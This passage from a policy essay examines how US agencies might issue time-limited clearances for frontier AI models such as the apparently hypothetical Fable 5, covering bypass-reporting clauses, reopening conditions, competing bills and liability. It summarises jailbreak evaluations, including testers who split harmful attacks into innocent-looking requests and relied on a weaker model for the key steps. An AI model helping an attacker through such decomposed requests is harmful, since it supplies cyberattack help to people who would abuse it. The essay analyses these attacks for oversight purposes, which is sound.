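Other measures have different weaknesses. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10. The number of developers and models a technique affects counts for 40%, how well it works across subjects for 30% and how dangerous the answers are for 30%. If testers try a technique on one model from each of five developers and it gets top marks for subjects and danger, it scores 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.8 for breaking one model and 10 for breaking all five. The score helps a bug-bounty programme compare techniques, but an official deciding about Heron needs to know how badly someone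 has broken that model.

FAR.AI instead estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A price is easier to check than a severity score, and officials could use it as a second reopening condition. But a price doesn't measure how much damage the attacker could then do, and $14,000 is very little to the foreign military intelligence services that worried the Commerce Department.

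The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Officials would need other conditions for biological risks, certified facts that turn out to be false, and models that attack people without being told to.

### Fable 5 on June 9

The key clauses for Fable 5 might have looked like this. The wording is invented, and the clauses describe capability gain and breadth in words because the scale did not yet exist.

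1. **Version.** This determination covers Claude Fable 5 as released today, with the weights, classifiers and settings identified in the annex. It does not cover Claude Mythos 5.
2. **Certified facts.** An Anthropic officer certifies that testers received this version, and that Anthropic has disclosed every successful bypass it knows of, including UK AISI's partial results.
3. **Scope.** The public may use Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers and cloud partners. The risk assessed is help with cyberattacks beyond what Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can give today.
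4. **Findings.** UK AISI attacked the classifiers for about two days. It got answers to single harmful questions and completed parts of longer attacks. Our confidence that the classifiers will stop casual users is high. For experts with several weeks, it is low.
5. **Outcome.** No objection, on the condition in clause 7.
6. **Agencies bound.** Until September 7, 2026, Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA will not restrict Fable 5 because of the risk in clause 3, except under clauses 8 and 9.
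7. **Bypasses.** Anthropic will send CAISI any bypass within 24 hours of confirming it, with the prompts. If the bypass gives attackers help that the three comparison models cannot, Anthropic will repair it within 14 days.
8. **Reopening.** The agencies may reopen this determination if a certified fact was false, if Anthropic breaks clause 7, or if CAISI shows that one technique makes Fable 5 complete at least five of the ten attacks in the annex. None of the comparison models can complete any of the ten.
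9. **Withdrawal.** The agencies will first send Anthropic their unclassified evidence and allow 72 hours for a reply and a repair. During that time they may require Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8. If attackers are using a technique that meets clause 8, or someone has published it, the Commerce Secretary may personally suspend Fable 5 at once for up to seven days.

An interim step is useful only if the developer can carry it out. Fable 5 already passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have redirected all coding requests there quickly. But the company could not have barred foreign users without barring others too.

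Officials might never have signed these clauses. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, so an accurate determination on June 9 may have been "no conclusion reached". Anthropic would then have known, before its customers started building on the model, that it had no promise to rely on.

### A narrow bypass

If the agencies had signed and Amazon had then reported its technique, Anthropic would have had to send CAISI the prompts within 24 hours of confirming that the technique worked. Officials would have received the technical details directly from Anthropic, as well as hearing from Amazon's chief executive.

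CAISI would then have tried the same work on the three comparison models. If it had found, as Anthropic later did, that all three could match Fable 5's results, the capability gain would have been zero. Anthropic would not have had to repair the bypass, and the agencies could not have used the bypass as a reason to reopen the determination.

Officials could still have asked for a voluntary repair. They could have tried Amazon's technique on the ten attacks in the annex to see whether it unlocked Fable 5's full abilities, as they feared. They could also have restricted Mythos 5, which the determination did not cover. But Amazon's report alone would not have been enough for them to order Fable 5 offline or cut off its foreign users.

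Anthropic would also have lost some freedom. It could not have withheld the prompts or settled the question by calling the bypass minor. If CAISI had found a flaw that only Fable 5 could identify, the company would have had 14 days to block the technique, even if that meant refusing more coding requests that were harmless.

Officials who feared what the next bypass might unlock would have disliked this result. But they already knew on June 9 how capable the model was, and could have refused to sign or asked for a lower threshold in clause 8.

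### A universal jailbreak

Suppose that on July 20 a researcher privately gives CAISI a technique that makes Fable 5 complete eight of the ten attacks. CAISI reproduces it on the identified version, so the agencies may reopen the determination. They send Anthropic the evidence, including the technique, because the company needs it to fix the weakness. That evening Anthropic starts sending all coding requests to Opus 4.8. The change annoys programmers, but other customers can keep using Fable 5.

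If Anthropic has a new classifier ready within 72 hours and the technique no longer works on any of the ten attacks, the agencies have no ground to withdraw their promise. If the technique still works on six, they can withdraw the promise and use whatever legal powers they have. Anthropic can dispute the test, for example if CAISI attacked Mythos 5 by mistake, but it can't argue that a rival's new model, released in July, can do the same things, because the comparison models are fixed until September 7.

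The agencies would have to move faster if the researcher had posted the technique online. The Commerce Secretary could suspend Fable 5 within the hour, without giving the 72 hours' notice. But the suspension would end after seven days unless the agencies withdrew the determination and gave their reasons, whereas Lutnick's real order had no such limit.

Some jailbreaks would be harder to classify. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5.1. Its testers split attacks into small requests that looked defensive or educational. Anthropic reports that its policy allowed each request and that the testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Six of ten such sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.

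It is debatable whether anyone has bypassed a safeguard if the developer allows every request, but CAISI would not have to settle that question. It could repeat the procedure with Opus 4.8 in place of Fable, and if the attack still worked, Fable had added nothing to it. This would test Anthropic's expectation that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.

### Objections to a written promise

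Officials' strongest reason to refuse is that they might face an unforeseen emergency. Clause 9 lets them suspend the model immediately if a serious technique is public or in use, and they keep all their powers over risks outside clause 3. But attackers might still do great harm by combining many small bypasses, none of which completes five of the ten attacks. Officials would then have to persuade Anthropic to act or wait for the term to end. The short term limits this danger, but the wait could still be almost 90 days. Officials could close the gap by adding "or in any other emergency", but Anthropic would then have little more protection than Lutnick's letter of June 30 gave it.

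The document could also make people feel safer than they should. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticised Anthropic for giving declines in safety little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Officials could make the same mistake, so the public summary should give the worst finding beside the outcome. For Fable 5, the reader would learn in one sentence that the agencies did not object and that UK AISI had completed parts of longer attacks. Officials could also forbid developers from advertising the outcome as approval, as the FDA does for cleared devices. Even so, many customers will read only the words "no objection".

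Publishing a determination could help attackers, although the annex would keep the exercises and jailbreaks secret. Publishing a withdrawal is riskier, because everyone would learn that a universal jailbreak exists and is worth looking for. The agencies could delay the public notice until the repair is ready, much as the SEC can delay publishing a letter for 120 days. But customers would meanwhile rely on a determination that officials had already reopened. Outsiders also can't check a secret annex, so they might never learn if one of the ten attacks was badly chosen.

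Finally, developers might delay a useful repair for fear of losing their protection. Clause 9 of the general draft should prevent most of this by letting them tighten safeguards at once. But they might then tighten too much, since they would never lose the promise by blocking more requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. Officials could record that figure and ask for an explanation if it rose sharply, because the blocked users would include defenders trying to repair their own software. The promise would still not cover a retrained model until officials had tested it. If Larkfield could fix a dangerous behavior in Heron only by changing the weights, it would have to either leave the flaw in place during testing or release the better model without the promise.

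## How a determination could be given legal force

The government could make the promises in a determination enforceable through a contract with the developer, a published agency rule, an executive order or a statute. An executive order would be the quickest way to restrain several agencies at once, but the next president could revoke it. Only Congress could both bind the whole government and limit what states and injured people can do.

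Suppose the agencies tell Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, that they will not object to the model for 90 days. The table shows which parties that promise could bind.

| Where the promise is | Other federal agencies | Later administrations | States | Injured people who sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or testing agreement | Only those that sign | Yes, but they may break it and pay | No | No |
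| Agency rule | Only those that adopt it | Until they repeal it | Only if Congress gave the agency that power | Only if Congress gave the agency that power |
| Executive order | Yes, where the law leaves them a choice | No | No | No |
| Statute | Yes | Until Congress changes it | If Congress chooses | If Congress chooses |

A contract, a rule or a new order would be compatible with the June 2 order's clause against mandatory licensing, as long as Larkfield could still release Heron without needing permission. The clause does not restrict Congress, which could make the review compulsory.

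### Contracts, rules and orders

The existing testing agreements would be a poor basis for a contract, because CAISI can't promise not to impose export controls that it doesn't administer. An official with authority over those controls would have to sign, and so would someone from each of the other agencies.

A new president would inherit the contract but might decide to break it. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment, which Congress ended in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the banks did not get the accounting treatment back. Larkfield might similarly win damages years after its customers had left. Courts are also reluctant to find that the government has given up a regulatory power unless the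 contract makes this unmistakable, so Larkfield's contract would have to name the export-control powers.

Commerce could instead publish a rule that the risks covered by a model's current determination are not grounds for requiring an export licence. Commerce would have to follow the rule until it repealed it, but it could do that almost at once. Agencies normally have to consult the public before repealing a rule, which can take months, but Congress exempted export controls from that requirement. The rule also would not bind the Treasury or the NSA. A policy statement would be weaker still, because an agency can usually replace one without consulting anyone.

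The president could solve the problem of divided agencies by ordering them all to respect a determination once the listed officials sign it. But Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his successor could do the same to his order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this point in a letter to Trump three weeks before the June order and urged him to work with Congress on a statute.

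An order also can't give officials powers that Congress has not granted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found that existing law allowed voluntary tests, but that it was unclear what legal authority the president would have to require vetting. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that agencies could refuse federal contracts to developers that had not completed an evaluation and been approved. Larkfield could still sell Heron to other customers without approval, but the review would be only partly voluntary because federal contracts would depend on it.

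None of these three routes would exempt Larkfield from state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Europe's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act already contains a limited version of this bargain. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under official supervision, following a plan it has agreed with the national authority.

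Suppose a company tests software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. When the tests end, the company can ask the authority for written proof of the activities it successfully completed. The authority also gives it an exit report on the tests, results and lessons learned. The company can use both documents to show that it complies with the Act. The officials and certifying bodies that later examine the software must take the documents "positively into account", but they can reach a different conclusion.

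If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, officials cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance on complying. For example, if the data protection authority did not take part, it could still fine the company for misusing patients' records. The company also remains liable for any harm its tests cause to other people.

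The sandbox would be a poor fit for Fable 5. It mainly covers the period before a product goes on sale, and it is designed for AI systems with particular uses, whereas the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. There is also little experience with sandboxes so far. Member states originally had until August 2, 2026 to open them, and the 2026 amendments to the Act gave them another year.

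### The FRONTIER Act, applied to June 12

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Three members from each party sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

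If the bill had been law on June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have issued a provisional order against Fable 5. He would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The order would have had to state what made the model dangerous, what Anthropic could do about it and when the restrictions would end.

Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing. Lutnick would have had to show the company all the information he had relied on, prove that adequate evidence supported the order, and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would have expired by July 27. To continue the restrictions, Lutnick would have needed to issue a final order with a written finding. That order would have lasted 90 days, and he could have renewed it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

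This is far better than the letter Anthropic received, but Lutnick or someone he chose would have run the hearing. Anthropic could not have gone to court until he issued a final order, except to challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. The real shutdown lasted 18 days, and one that short could have ended before a judge could consider it.

The bill's strongest protection is that Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. However, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. If the bill had been law, he could have argued that it did not cover this ground. Congress could close this gap by listing the powers that officials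 may not use against a model while a determination is in force, as it did for foreign-investment clearances.

The bill's definitions would also cause disputes. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other AI models could find the same flaws. The bill excludes information that people can get in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic could still have argued that help from GPT-5.5 was "publicly available". That phrase appears in another part of the definition, which does not specify whether rival models count.

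The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. If a developer found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing, officials could not use the new emergency power against it, and the bill would not protect the developer from other powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers to cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Developers would find it harder to avoid these thresholds through clever engineering.

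Even with better definitions, the bill would set rules for blocking a model but give developers no way to get one cleared. Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that nobody would have to decide before launch whether to block a model. Congress could require the secretary to answer a developer's request within, say, 30 days. If the answer was "no objection", officials could use the emergency power during its term only if a reopening condition occurred.

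### The competing bills

Lawmakers have since proposed stronger measures. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The same week, three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act. The table also includes the July version and a draft that Anthropic showed to members of Congress.

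| Proposal | Who tests | Does a developer need approval? | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | No | Commerce secretary | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | No | The government | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | It must meet government safety standards | Commerce secretary | Keeps them |
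| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes | The government | Keeps them |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | No | A judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some |

Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring a determination for every release, because a developer would need an official answer before launching. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways, such as having officials test models before companies use them internally. But apart from the emergency power, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the 2026 pace, Anthropic could release seven or eight versions of Fable in that time.

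In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three bills Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still face state requirements after receiving a federal determination. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described one of the three, the SAFE AI Act, as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor, since Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised one.

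### Should anyone have to approve a release?

People who disagree about mandatory review often agree that the June shutdown was a bad way to do it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval because officials could favour large companies or punish ones they dislike. The danger of punishment is greater for a product that people use to express themselves. But Cato argues that the informal process may be worse. A regulator acting under a statute would have to publish its technical reasons and allow an appeal, while a company that declines a "voluntary" test can only guess how officials will respond. Cato therefore wants Congress to set clear rules limited to significant risks.

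Cato writes that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that Fable 5 was safe. This slightly overstates Anthropic's published statement, which described joint testing, but Cato's argument doesn't depend on this detail. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reached a similar conclusion from a more pro-regulation position. It accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the new system "arbitrary" because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

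Sexton wants compulsory review because a developer can leave a voluntary system at any time. He compares frontier models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before the public uses them. He concedes that agencies can take years over decisions while developers release models every few months, and that a president could abuse the power to block releases. He would make decisions temporary and reversible where possible, which fits a 90-day determination.

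Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports review before release. To guard against favouritism, it proposes that reviewers step aside if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Under such a rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Fable 5 while their department was fighting Anthropic in court. The rule might exclude some of the government's best experts from a review, but it would make the result easier to trust.

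Helen Toner has proposed regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, rather than a check at launch. She told Axios that a company's staff could misuse an unreleased model, or that the model could leak to adversaries. A check at launch would come too late for either. Each quarterly assessment could still end in a determination, which would cover the company's most capable models, including their internal use, for the next three months. But a new model released between assessments would need a quick extra check or go without protection.

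Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours binding rules on his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

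The charge is worth taking seriously, partly because a rich developer can pay for evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, adds that companies tend to set standards they can meet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably would not have met that test.

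But the FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds, and Bot Mutiny notes that the language mirrors California law, so the thresholds are not good evidence of capture. A limit on training would also be costly for Anthropic. Congress can reduce the burden on new competitors by exempting them. The July FRONTIER text would require continuing assessment by a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

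### Should clearance protect a developer from lawsuits?

Suppose a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's network during the 90-day term, and the hospital loses $40 million. If the determination barred the hospital from suing, the hospital or its insurer would bear the loss even if Larkfield had been careless.

There is a good argument for some protection. In a voluntary system, a developer needs a reason to apply, and the government's promise not to act may not be enough. Applying could even make lawsuits riskier for Larkfield, because it must certify every bypass it knows about. The hospital's lawyers could use that list to show that Larkfield launched Heron despite known weaknesses. A less honest company might avoid looking for bypasses. Justice Scalia's worry about juries in *Riegel* also applies here, because a jury might overlook the hospitals that had used Heron to repair their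 software.

The case against protection is stronger for now. Nobody yet knows how to examine a frontier model as thoroughly as the FDA examined the catheter in *Riegel*. Testers can easily miss the rare failures that cause the greatest harm, and Larkfield will know more about Heron than officials who examined it for a few weeks. If the company still has to pay for harm it could have prevented, it has a reason to keep looking for weaknesses after it gets the letter.

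Most recent proposals favour people harmed by AI. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and Toner wants both legal liability and outside audits. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The July FRONTIER text would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting but preserve generally applicable laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive.

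That bill would, however, give the private verifiers broad immunity, with a narrow exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Without immunity, a small testing firm might refuse to assess a model if a lawsuit over it could bankrupt the firm. But the developer pays the verifier, so the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the few things pushing a careless verifier to work harder.

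Congress could follow the European approach by protecting a developer from government penalties while leaving injured people free to sue. Courts could treat the determination as evidence of how careful the developer had been. Larkfield could point out that it disclosed its known bypasses and met every condition. The hospital could point out that officials had recorded low confidence in the safeguards against experts. Larkfield would lose the benefit of the determination if it had certified something false.

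If Congress later decided that developers needed more protection, it could also create a compensation fund. It did this for vaccines in 1986, when it limited lawsuits against manufacturers and financed payments to injured people through a tax on each dose. This would be harder for AI, because a hospital that was attacked might never learn which model the attacker had used.

### Who would do the work?

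A 30-day statutory deadline wouldn't ensure good determinations if the office making them were understaffed. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, while Transformer reported $10 million. Five developers might need about 24 determinations a year. If CAISI spent its whole $15 million on those, it would have $625,000 per determination to cover staff, computing and secure facilities. At $100 million a year, the minimum Sexton recommends, it would have about $4.2 million per determination.

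More money would not immediately solve the staffing problem, because developers can pay much more for the skills testers need. The agency also needs a firmer legal basis. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised and funded CAISI by statute, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Private verifiers could share the work. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. But verifiers would find it harder to use classified information, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps because the developers pay them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must provide independent checks first, because a private market for them doesn't yet exist. The government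 could hand over some of the work later but should keep the power to act.

Fees could also provide money. Frontier developers could afford far more than the IRS charges for a pricing agreement. A fee of $1 million per determination would raise $24 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. The developer would have to pay before testing began and get no refund if officials objected, so that CAISI would not earn more by saying yes. Even then, CAISI might worry about driving away applicants in a voluntary system, so Congress should cover most of the cost.
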